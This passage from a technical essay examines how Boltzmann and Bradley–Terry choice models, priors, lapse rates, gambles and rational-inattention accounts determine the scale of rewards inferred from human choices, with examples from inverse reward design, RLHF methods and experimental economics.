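If no choice contradicts a hypothesis, only the prior limits its scale. Suppose the modeller spreads the prior for k evenly between 0 and some upper limit. The posterior mean of k for the two passengers is then:

| Upper limit of k | Posterior mean, eight of ten | Posterior mean, ten of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 501 |

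Two contrary choices are enough to make the upper limit irrelevant. Without them, the posterior mean is roughly half the limit the modeller picked.

Instead of a hard limit, a modeller might use a prior whose density falls gradually, for example as 1/k² for large k. The area under this tail is finite, so the prior is a valid probability distribution. To find the mean, however, we multiply the density by k, which leaves 1/k. The area under 1/k from 10 to 100 is ln 10, or about 2.3, and it is the same for every further factor of ten, so the total is infinite. When all ten choices agree, the likelihood stays close to 1 for large k, so the posterior mean is also infinite. A system that acted on this mean would accept any finite loss of comfort or time for a slightly safer route. For the passenger who took the safe route eight times, the likelihood falls as exp(−2k), which is fast enough to keep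 the mean finite.

This is a practical concern because the Cauchy distribution, which Gelman and colleagues recommended in 2008 as a default prior for logistic regression weights, is a bell-shaped curve whose heavy tails fall as 1/k². Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a weight exists if and only if its measurement does not separate the data by itself. If only a combination of measurements separates the data, several weights must become large together, and independent priors make this rare enough for the means to be finite. Even then, they find that posterior samples can be unusually large, and they recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal distribution.

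A lighter tail guarantees a finite estimate of the scale, but the prior still mostly determines that estimate, as in the table. Two modellers with different priors will therefore get different estimates even if they use the same ten trips.

Reward models for language models can have the same problem. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how Bradley–Terry training can drive the predicted preference probabilities to 1. To prevent this, the paper adds a term to the training objective that penalizes departures from a prior. As a predicted probability approaches 1, this term pushes the score difference back with a strength inversely proportional to the remaining gap, so the best fit has a finite difference. Its size depends partly on the prior and on the weight engineers give the term.

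### Outcomes that never differed between the options

The penalty also vanishes for outcomes that are the same across all the options in each recorded choice. Suppose that none of the routes the passenger could choose from included a ferry. Two hypotheses that differ only in whether a ferry crossing has a reward of −1 or −1,000,000 then assign the same probability to every recorded trip. If every route includes the same toll bridge, the reward for crossing it cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the likelihood either. The passenger's two mistaken trips on the smooth route limit how much comfort and safety can matter, but they don't limit how bad a ferry crossing could be.

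Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited Boltzmann comparisons between complete courses of events do not constrain the rewards of unreachable events. Similarly, Butler and Whelan show that if a person has compared options within each of two sets but never across them, any probability from 0 to 1 of choosing an option from one set over an option from the other fits the data equally well.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take this kind of ignorance as their starting point. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She tests it in an environment without lava and forgets that lava might exist. A robot that took her function literally might later drive straight into some. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the function as evidence about what Alice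 wants, and should ask how well it would have served her in the environment where she tested it:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the set of feature weights that Alice wrote down, and w is a hypothesis about the weights she has in mind. φ̃ is the average of the features that the robot encounters in the test environment when it follows w̃. The formula is the Boltzmann model again, except that Alice is choosing between reward functions instead of routes. No behaviour in that environment touches lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for everything she could have written, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about the lava weight from w̃.

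The probabilities must add up to one over all the functions that Alice could have written, and that sum is hard to compute. One of the paper's two approximations replaces it with a sum over the robot's possible paths. The robot then reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations, each by someone with a rationality coefficient of 1. A larger β makes the evidence stronger, but the common unit stays at 1 instead of shrinking to 1/β.

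Under a prior in which lava is as likely to be good as bad, the posterior mean reward of lava is zero, and a robot that maximized it would treat lava as neither good nor bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this approach because it ignores the uncertainty in the posterior. Their robot instead draws a sample of weights from the posterior and looks for the path whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest. On test maps with 5% lava, it entered the lava less often than a robot that followed Alice's function literally, including when it had to infer the terrain from 50 noisy measurements. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier had first sorted all terrain into the three types that Alice knew about. They also acknowledge that this caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava.

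### The missing reference point

Adding a constant to all the rewards of one hypothesis can change which hypothesis is the worst case. This is a problem when planning for the worst case, but not when planning with the posterior mean. According to the paper, rewards therefore need to be measured relative to a reference point.

The passenger's two routes show why. If we measure rewards relative to the safe route, that route gets 0 under both hypotheses. The smooth route gets 1 under "comfort" and −s under "safety", so its worst case is −s and the system takes the safe route. If we measure relative to the smooth route, that route gets 0 under both hypotheses, and the safe route gets −1 under "comfort" and s under "safety". The safe route's worst case is now −1, so the system takes the smooth route. The choice therefore depends on the reference point and not on the size of s.

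Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- The robot's starting state, which every hypothesis values at zero. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features from the training environment. A very uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- A separate constant for each hypothesis, which makes the reward of a path equal to the logarithm of the path's probability under that hypothesis. This roughly controls for how much reward the environment offers in total.

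The training average worked best. They think this is because their test maps resembled the training map closely enough for a familiar kind of path to exist, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Later work has kept both ways of planning. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the engineer write a separate reward function for each training environment, combines them into one posterior, and plans with its mean. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists comparison with baseline features among the ways to plan cautiously.

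A reference point fixes the zero of each hypothesis but not its scale. Suppose a cell of grass has a reward of −0.2 relative to the reference point. If the worst lava weight in the sample is −10, the robot will cross up to 50 cells of grass to avoid one cell of lava. If the worst weight is −1,000, it will cross up to 5,000. Alice's function gives no information about which weight is right, so the length of the detour depends on how widely the modeller spread the prior.

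### What gambles add

An obvious remedy is to ask about the untested outcome, but nobody can offer a passenger a series of real choices between a delay and a serious accident. It is easier to offer a small chance of one. Suppose the passenger can accept a certain delay, which costs c in reward, or a shorter route with probability p of an accident, which costs M. The risky route is better by c − pM, so

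P(risky route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − pM)))

When p = c/M, the difference is zero and the passenger takes each route half the time, whatever β is. The modeller can therefore vary p until the choices split evenly, and read off the ratio

M / c = 1 / p

If the even split comes at 1 in 1,000, the accident is 1,000 times as bad as the delay. Uncertainty about β doesn't affect this result.

Economists used this idea long before reward inference existed. *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports an experiment that *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) describes as perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. The experimenters repeatedly offered small bets to nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, and recorded how often each person accepted each bet. A bet would either lose the person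 five cents or win them a stated amount. If someone accepts half the time when the chance of winning is one third, winning the stated amount adds twice as much utility for them as losing five cents takes away.

Gambles also restore the penalty for exaggerated stakes. Suppose the delay's disutility c is 2, β = 1, and the passenger accepts an accident risk of 1 in 1,000 on one trip to avoid the delay. If a hypothesis makes the accident 100,000 times as bad as the delay, the risky route's expected utility is lower by 100c − c, or 198, and the passenger's choice has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶. Before the gamble, the hypothesis could have fitted the record as well as any other.

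The point of indifference, like any preference between lotteries, does not depend on the overall scale of the hypothesis. In the Boltzmann model, the scale affects how sharply the passenger switches from one route to the other as p passes that point. The table compares two passengers who are both indifferent at p = 1 in 1,000, with β = 1.

| Accident risk on the short route | Takes it if c = 2 and M = 2,000 | Takes it if c = 10 and M = 10,000 |
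|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 9 in 10,000 | 55% | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 500 | 12% | 0.005% |

Gambles can also make up for the shortage of mistakes at high stakes. A passenger for whom a delay has a reward of −10 would almost never choose it over a route with no accident risk. But if the route has an accident risk of 9 in 10,000, the two options differ by only 1 in expected reward, and the passenger picks the worse one 27% of the time. A few dozen such choices give a usable estimate of the scale, whereas direct comparisons might require thousands.

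This relies on the passenger distinguishing a risk of 9 in 10,000 from one of 10 in 10,000 and weighing both accurately. If the passenger treats every small risk as ten times larger than it is, the even split comes at a tenth of the correct p, and the modeller concludes that the accident is ten times as bad as the passenger thinks.

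## How the assumed error distribution sets the size of the penalty

Bayes' theorem doesn't penalize large stakes by itself. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, and the likelihood falls exponentially only because the Bradley–Terry model makes large errors of judgment exponentially rare. Suppose again that the passenger perceives each route's reward plus a random disturbance, and takes the route that seems better. They make a contrary choice when the disturbances favour the worse route by more than the true gap, so

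P(contrary choice) = 1 − F(kd)

Here d is the reward gap before scaling, k is the scale, and F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two disturbances is less than x.

Every distribution of the disturbances gives a choice rule of this kind. Gumbel disturbances give the Bradley–Terry model, because the difference between two of them is logistic. The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed normal disturbances in 1927, and their difference is also normal. A modeller could instead use the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, or add a lapse rate, a fixed probability that the person answers at random whatever the stakes.

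The table gives the probability of one contrary choice under each model. The normal difference has a standard deviation of 1, and the other distributions have their standard scale.

| Error model | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.16 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Cauchy | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Logistic with 10% lapse rate | 0.29 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

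With normal errors, the probability of a contrary choice falls roughly as exp(−(kd)²/2), so the penalty grows with the square of the gap. With Cauchy errors, the probability falls only as 1/(πkd). A hypothesis's contribution to the posterior mean therefore levels off as k grows after one contrary choice, and shrinks only as 1/k after two. With a lapse rate, the contribution keeps growing in proportion to k after any number of contrary choices.

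Ordinary choices provide little evidence about whether the logistic or the normal model is right. If we stretch the normal curve to match the logistic one as closely as possible, their predictions never differ by more than one percentage point. But where the logistic curve gives a contrary choice a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, the matched normal curve gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, some 20,000 times smaller. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, say that researchers fitting such curves to perceptual judgments usually have little reason to prefer one shape in advance, and that the estimated midpoint and slope rarely depend much on the shape. The penalty for very large stakes does depend on the shape, because it comes from the part of the curve where there are hardly any data. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for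 learning reward functions*, call an algorithm's reliance on noise with such a specific structure "an undesirable crutch".

### A constant chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula when they fitted rewards to judgments of video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. With β = 1, the formula becomes

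P(better option chosen) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−kd))

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the error rate never falls below 5%. Knox and colleagues note that the paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%.

For the passenger who took the safe route on eight trips out of ten, the likelihood is now

L(k) = [0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−k))]⁸ × [0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(k))]²

The best fit moves from k = 1.39 to k = 1.61 and still has a likelihood of 0.0067. As k grows without limit, the likelihood approaches 0.95⁸ × 0.05², or about 0.0017, which is still about a quarter of the maximum.

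| k | Likelihood, no lapses | Likelihood, 10% lapse rate | k × likelihood, no lapses | k × likelihood, 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0063 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.017 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.0017 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.17 |

Without lapses, the posterior mean of k was 1.6 whether the prior was spread evenly up to 10, 100 or 1,000. With a 10% lapse rate, the means were 3.8, 47 and 496. With lapses and a prior that has no upper limit and whose density falls as 1/k², the mean is infinite for every finite record, because the likelihood does not approach zero as k grows.

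The lapse rate also affects the choice between "comfort" (smooth route better by 1) and "safety" (safe route better by s). Without it, if the two hypotheses start out equally probable and the passenger has taken the smooth route once, no value of s makes the system choose the safe route. With it, that trip has a probability of 0.71 under "comfort" and at least 0.05 under "safety", so the system chooses the safe route for any s above about 14. Each further trip on the smooth route multiplies this threshold by 14. After ten trips in total, the threshold is about 300 billion, but a larger s would still make the system choose the safe route.

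### Lapses in psychophysics

Lapse rates are standard in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, an observer tries to detect a pattern at several levels of contrast, and the researcher fits an S-shaped curve to the proportion of correct answers. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the curve as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

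where x is the strength of the stimulus and F rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is 0.5 when there are two possible answers, and λ is the error rate on the easiest trials.

They give an example with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer answers every trial at the strongest stimulus correctly until the last, when they blink and guess wrong. If λ is fixed at zero, that one answer reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The curve had predicted almost certain success, so it has to be flatter to make the error less improbable. If λ can vary, the fit attributes the error to a lapse rate of 0.014 and the slope is 1.062. The slope corresponds to the scale of a reward hypothesis, so a similar slip by the passenger could make safety seem about half as important to them as it is.

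Wichmann and Hill limit the lapse rate λ to 0.06, and suggest that an observer with a higher rate needs to be encouraged or replaced. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which corresponds to λ = 0.05. Among later papers, *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* limits λ to 0.01, whereas *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows up to 0.1, partly because elderly participants may be less attentive.

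Letting the lapse rate λ vary may not remove all of the bias. Nicolaas Prins repeated the simulations in 2012. According to his abstract, he confirmed that ignoring lapses distorts the estimates, but he still found significant bias when he let the lapse rate vary as Wichmann and Hill recommend.

The data may also contain almost no information about lapses. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, warns that this happens when few or no trials are so easy that performance has nearly levelled off. The passenger's ten trips have this problem because the gap was the same on all of them. If the lapse rate can take any value, unlimited stakes with 40% random choices fit the record just as well as k = 1.39 with no lapses, since both predict the safe route 80% of the time.

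To tell these explanations apart, the modeller needs some questions that are easy under every hypothesis, such as a choice between the same road with and without an hour's pointless wait. Psychologists call these catch trials. *Psychophysics with children* used 16 of them, and most participants made no errors, while the rest generally made one or two. Random answers are right half the time, so one error in 16 corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5%. That makes 16 trials enough for only a rough estimate of any one person's lapse rate. An error on an easy trial isn't always a lapse, because the observer might have low sensitivity to even the easiest stimulus tested. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts as lapses only errors that would persist however strong the stimulus became.

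### Noise corrections in preference learning

Few current methods for training language models seem to have kept the lapse rate. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven methods and list four under the Bradley–Terry model and none under a model with lapses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the plain logistic formula, as does a recent variant, *TLRS-DPO* (2026). But *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the DPO derivation also works with other models of preference.

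Some tests of robustness to noise also use the logistic formula. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differ from their noiseless versions. This is a lot of noise, but it all comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so it includes almost no mistakes on comparisons with a very large reward gap.

Knox and colleagues tested whether a lapse rate improves predictions of real people's judgments. They used 1,812 comparisons between short drives in a delivery game, and fitted the lapse rate along with each of three preference models. To their surprise, each model's average prediction error stayed the same to three decimal places. However, they had already excluded 58 of their 143 participants for poor scores on a comprehension survey, and another 35 for preferring at least once to hit a sheep. This screening removed many of the gross mistakes that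 a lapse rate is meant to explain, so the result is weak evidence about unscreened data.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction called Robust DPO, intended to stop a model from fitting mistaken labels. It assumes that each label has a probability ε of being reversed, and the guide says that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. A 5% chance of reversal gives the same choice probabilities as a 10% lapse rate, but Robust DPO corrects the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) instead of changing the likelihood:

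corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.05, the formula changes the passenger's eight agreeing and two contrary choices to 8.33 and 1.67. The corrected score still penalizes large k exponentially, though at a slightly lower rate. If all ten choices agree, the corrected number of contrary choices is −0.56, and raising k improves the fit without limit.

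Label smoothing, a technique from classification, has the opposite effect on the counts. Training treats each label as 95% the recorded answer and 5% the other one. Eight agreeing and two contrary choices become 7.7 and 2.3, and ten agreeing choices become 9.5 and 0.5. Because the other answer always gets some weight, the best fit is finite even when the person never makes a contrary choice.

| Treatment of noise | Best k, eight of ten | Best k, ten of ten | Score for large k, eight of ten |
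|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | No finite value | Falls as exp(−2k) |
| 10% lapse rate | 1.61 | No finite value | Levels off |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.05 | 1.61 | No finite value | Falls as exp(−1.67k) |
| 5% label smoothing | 1.21 | 2.94 | Falls as exp(−2.3k) |

Methods for handling unreliable labels can therefore treat large stakes very differently. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Raheja and Pochhi also compare, was a response to overfitting when preferences are deterministic. Its loss is the squared distance between the fitted reward difference and a target of 1. For the passenger's two records, differences of 0.6 and 1 would minimize this loss. The target keeps the difference from growing without limit, but it also sets the unit by convention, because the designer chooses it.

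### Putting the bound in the prior

Suppose safety matters a great deal to the passenger, who misreads the map once and gives up a safety advantage of 10. Without a lapse rate, that mistake has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the true hypothesis and 1 in 2 under the hypothesis that the passenger is indifferent. The mistake therefore favours indifference by a factor of about 11,000, and the system may greatly underestimate the danger. With a 10% lapse rate, the mistake has a probability of 5% under the true hypothesis, so the factor is only 10, and a modest number of correct choices can make up for it. But the lapse rate also limits the evidence against a false hypothesis with a gap of 10 million, because each choice that contradicts it favours indifference by the same factor of only 10.

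Rewards still have a common unit when the model includes a lapse rate, because a passenger who is paying attention still chooses the better route about 73% of the time when the reward difference is 1/β. The lapse rate removes only the limit on large stakes, which the modeller can replace with a prior that has an explicit maximum. The argument for doing this is that other people can see and dispute an explicit maximum, whereas the logistic tail imposes its limit through an assumption about errors that modellers have few data to check.

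Christiano and colleagues also controlled the scale separately from the lapse rate. They penalized large weights in their reward networks and normalized the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before using them for training. As a result, the system's behaviour didn't depend on the original size of the rewards, which the lapse rate had left uncertain.

If the prior has an explicit maximum, more data can make up for the weaker penalty. If the passenger keeps taking the safe route 80% of the time, every ten trips reduce the likelihood of very large k by a factor of four relative to the best fit. After 200 trips, the posterior mean is about 1.6 even if the prior extends to 1,000. The extra trips help because the passenger makes contrary choices more often than lapses alone would produce. If they take the safe route 95% of the time, lapses can account for all the contrary choices,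 and the posterior mean stays near half the maximum however many trips the modeller records.

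## Whether people choose more consistently when more is at stake

A prior with an explicit maximum limits how large rewards can be, but below that maximum their size still depends on β. The Boltzmann model can measure rewards this way only if people really do make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose. That idea combines three claims:

- Within one kind of choice, such as choices between routes that differ only in comfort, people choose more consistently when the stakes are higher.
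- The log-odds of the better choice rise in proportion to the stakes, so doubling the reward difference doubles the log-odds.
- The log-odds rise at the same rate in every kind of choice, so a single β covers comfort, safety and everything else.

A system that averages the "comfort" and "safety" hypotheses relies on all three claims. Researchers can't test the third, that β is the same under both hypotheses, across rival hypotheses about one passenger. But most people care about both comfort and safety, so researchers can compare how consistently a person makes choices about each. If that person's β differs between the two kinds of choice, there is little reason to assume it is the same under two hypotheses about them.

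### What β stands for

These claims can be tested only if "reward" means something we can measure separately from the choice odds, such as how much money or time the person would give up. Under Luce's condition on relative odds, a person chooses as if each option had a number v and the probability of choosing it were proportional to exp(v). Luce's theory has no separate β, because v is whatever number reproduces the odds. If reward means v, people choose more consistently at higher stakes by definition.

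If noisy choices come from errors of judgment, β reflects the spread of those errors, which are assumed to follow a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for errors to follow that distribution. This account also assumes the spread rather than explaining it, so it gives no reason to expect errors to be equally large when people judge comfort and when they judge danger.

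Two other accounts treat mistakes as the result of saving effort. In Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, a person starts with habitual choice probabilities Q and changes them to P by deliberating. Better choices bring more utility, but moving further from habit costs more effort. The person therefore picks P to maximize

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

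The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures, in units of information, how far deliberation has moved the person from their habits, and β sets the weight of utility relative to information. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) exp(β U(x)), which is the Boltzmann model when Q is the same for every option.

A simple search procedure produces the same probabilities. The passenger draws a route at random and takes it with probability exp(−βd), where d is how far it falls short of the best route available. Otherwise they draw again. With two routes, the odds in favour of the better one are therefore exp(βd) to one. A passenger with a higher β rejects more routes and searches longer. Many things can cut a search short, and the central assumption of Ortega and colleagues is that a single number can represent all of them.

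Matějka and McKay start from a person who doesn't know what the options are worth. In their example, a traveller chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. They know how long the train takes but not whether either bus is fast, and they can find out more by checking the timetable or asking other people. They may ask anything they like, but each unit of information reduces their payoff by λ. The amount of information is the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the traveller would have to ask. This approach is called rational inattention because the person ignores whatever isn't worth the effort of learning.

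The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

P(i) = P⁰(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P⁰(j) exp(v(j)/λ)

where v(i) is the true payoff of option i, and P⁰(i) is the probability of choosing it averaged over all the situations the person might be in. If the options look alike beforehand, the P⁰ terms cancel and the Boltzmann model remains, with β = 1/λ. On this account, β is the inverse of the price of attention in units of reward.

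If the options don't look alike beforehand, a modeller can mistake habit for reward. Suppose the smooth route usually turns out better, and the passenger takes it on 80% of trips overall. By the formula, they also take it 80% of the time when the two routes are equally good. A modeller who leaves out P⁰ and sets β to 1 would infer a reward difference of 1.4 from those trips, although the true difference is zero.

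A shared β therefore assumes that the effort of taking in a unit of information reduces reward by the same amount under every hypothesis. Suppose the passenger can judge comfort from a photograph of the road but has to work through police records to judge safety. If each unit of information reduces reward by 1 for comfort and by 5 for safety, a safety advantage of 5 leads to the same 73% consistency as a comfort advantage of 1. A modeller who assumes β = 1 for both would conclude that the two advantages matter equally.

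Pitis observes that the Boltzmann formula can be derived from perceptual noise, from information costs and from his own axioms, and he takes this as evidence of its importance. His axioms prescribe how an agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people do choose. None of these derivations requires β to be the same for comfort and safety.

Even the shape depends on how we measure the cost of information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for given prior beliefs, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random disturbances to the rewards, if the cost of information has a suitable form. One example is a model with normal disturbances, which carry a much heavier penalty for large stakes.

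### A price for attention or a fixed supply

In Matějka and McKay's model, multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing λ, the reward a person gives up per unit of information, by ten. The person gathers more information because more is at stake, and so makes fewer mistakes. In an earlier version by the economist Christopher Sims, the person has a fixed capacity for information instead of giving up reward for each unit. The formula still holds, but λ becomes a shadow price, the extra reward per unit of added capacity.

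Matějka and McKay note that the two versions differ when we compare choice problems. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the shadow price by ten, because extra capacity is now worth ten times as much. The ratio v/λ stays the same, so the choices do too.

Suppose the passenger knows that one of two routes is better by d, but not which one. One bit of information would identify the better route.

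| Advantage of better route (d) | Information bought at λ = 1 | Better route taken at λ = 1 | Better route taken with a fixed capacity of 0.16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.47 bits | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.94 bits | 99.3% | 73% |

β stays at 1 for the passenger who gives up reward to attend more closely, but for the passenger with a fixed capacity it falls from 1 to 0.2 as the advantage grows from 1 to 5. Multiplying all of the fixed-capacity passenger's rewards by k doesn't change the predicted choices, so contrary choices are no longer evidence against large stakes.

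Even with a fixed capacity, the passenger can choose more consistently when more is at stake within a single problem. If they don't know in advance whether the advantage will be 1 or 5, the same shadow price applies in both cases, and they make fewer mistakes when the advantage is 5. A modeller who looked only at such a problem would find a constant β. The two versions make different predictions only when the whole range of payoffs changes.

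### A hundredfold increase in pay

An experimenter can increase the reward difference between two options by making the options more different, for example by comparing a smooth road with a much rougher one, or by keeping the question the same and paying more for the right answer. The first method usually also makes the better option easier to recognize. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference in reward, so both methods have the same effect in it when they increase that difference by the same amount.

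People make fewer mistakes when the options themselves differ more, as the S-shaped curves of psychophysics show. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested the effect of higher pay on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different type with a bonus. Depending on the session, the bonus for a correct answer was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130). The larger bonus exceeded the students' median monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

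The six tasks covered four well-known reasoning errors, two of them in both an abstract and a more intuitive version. In one task, the students had to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The answer is 5 shillings, but many people say 10. In another, they had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. In the others, they had to give the probability of an event given some evidence, such as cancer after a positive test, or make a numerical estimate after seeing an irrelevant number.

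Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% more time on the questions than those offered the smaller one. But they did statistically significantly better on only one of the six tasks, the one with the bat and ball, where performance improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Depending on the task, the data rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40% and 90% of the answers wrong. A group of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted, on average, that performance would improve by 25% between the smaller and the larger bonus.

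A constant β predicts a far bigger improvement. The card task has 16 possible selections, and students chose the right one about 14% of the time in the abstract version, averaged over all levels of pay. If all the wrong selections are equally bad, this rate implies that β times the reward difference is about 0.89. Suppose the larger bonus felt only ten times as valuable as the smaller one, because money matters less the more of it one has. The product would then rise to about 8.9, and more than 99% of selections would be correct.

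The results from Enke and colleagues are strong evidence that people don't always convert higher stakes into better answers, but they don't apply directly to choices about values. The study deliberately used tasks with an objectively correct answer, where errors come from reasoning and not from preferences. A passenger deciding how much comfort to give up for safety has no such answer to find. The errors in the study also differ from those in the Boltzmann model, which are random errors around the true reward. A student who is sure of the wrong answer, that the ball costs 10 shillings, will give it for any bonus.

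But the passenger can still be wrong about the facts. If they misread accident statistics and believe the more dangerous road is the safer one, they will keep choosing it however serious the accidents are. A system that assumes a constant β would conclude that they hardly care about safety. Enke and colleagues suggest that higher pay makes people rely less on intuition, but that this doesn't help when they lack the skills to solve the problem. This fits their finding that students who spent longer on a problem did hardly any better than others with the same bonus.

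In earlier experiments on preferences and strategic games, higher stakes often changed behaviour dramatically. In several kinds of game, players came closer to the equilibrium that game theory predicts. This looks more like the Boltzmann model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but behaviour can also change for other reasons. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects $1 out of $10 but accepts $100 out of $1,000 may have made no mistake in either case, because refusing an unfair offer may be worth more than $1 to them but less than $100.

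There is good evidence that people choose more consistently when a larger reward difference is also easier to see. The evidence is much weaker when only the consequences grow. This is a problem for reward inference because many serious dangers are hard to see. For example, a contaminated glass of water can look exactly like a clean one.

### Whether the log-odds rise in proportion

Modellers can test proportionality without an independent measure of reward. If the passenger takes route A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the log-odds of those two choices should add, so the passenger should take A over C 90% of the time. But other error models predict nearly the same rate. With normal errors it is 91%, and with logistic errors and a 10% lapse rate it is 88%. Telling 88% from 90% takes well over a thousand answers to the same question, and a passenger who remembers their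 earlier answers can't give that many independent ones.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect the log-odds to grow less than proportionally with the stakes. If each additional unit of attention takes more effort than the last, higher stakes will raise the effort per unit because people will use more attention. Suppose the reward difference doubles from 1 to 2 and the effort per additional unit of attention rises from 1 to 1.5. The log-odds then increase only from 1 to 1.33, so the passenger takes the better route 79% of the time instead of the 88% predicted with a constant β.

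Money provides an independent measure of the stakes, at least for small sums. For *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, who each made 250 choices between two lotteries. One lottery might offer a 30% chance of $60 and the other a 70% chance of $25. The prizes ranged from $1 to $99. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on one of their choices. For about half of them, the lottery they chose paid out at random. The others always received the expected value of the lottery they chose, so they faced no risk.

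Juechems and colleagues modeled participants' choices by assuming that a prize of x dollars has a subjective value of x to the power κ, and that noise of a constant size affects the comparison between options. If κ is 1, consistency depends on the difference in dollars, but if κ is less than 1, a given difference has less effect when both prizes are large. Their estimates of κ were reliably below 1 for both groups in each of two experiments.

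The effect on consistency can be large. With κ = 0.5, one of the paper's illustrative values, a sure $10 is worth 2.16 more than a sure $1 in subjective value, but $90 is worth only 0.49 more than $81. If a person picks $10 over $1 90% of the time, they should pick $90 over $81 only 62% of the time, although the gain is $9 in both cases. Real people would surely do better with such simple amounts, but the lotteries required them to combine prizes with probabilities, which is much harder. A modeller who measured rewards in dollars would estimate a β less than a quarter as large for the larger prizes.

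Economists usually explain a κ below 1 as aversion to risk, but that can't explain the choices of participants who always received the expected value. Diminishing value of money is also an unlikely explanation, since a tenth dollar is probably worth nearly as much to anyone as the first. Juechems and colleagues propose that compressing large values is a good way to cope with noise. Small differences are the easiest to get wrong, and compression makes differences between small prizes stand out, though it causes some mistakes between large ones. In their simulations, a noisy decision-maker earned the most with a compressed scale, whereas one without noise did best with the true values.

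If they are right, the compressed values are part of how people make decisions and don't show what people want. A Boltzmann model can reproduce the choices by assigning $90 hardly more reward than $81, but a system that acted on the resulting posterior mean reward would give up too much money when the sums were large.

A brain with limited precision could also adjust to the range of values it is comparing, which neuroscientists call range adaptation. Suppose a person's error is proportional to the range of offers, and they choose correctly 90% of the time when two offers differ by half the range. If offers run from $0 to $10, they choose correctly 90% of the time when the difference is $5. If offers run up to $100, they choose correctly only 55% of the time with the same $5 difference, and need a $50 difference to reach 90%. The passenger with a fixed capacity for attention behaves in much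 the same way.

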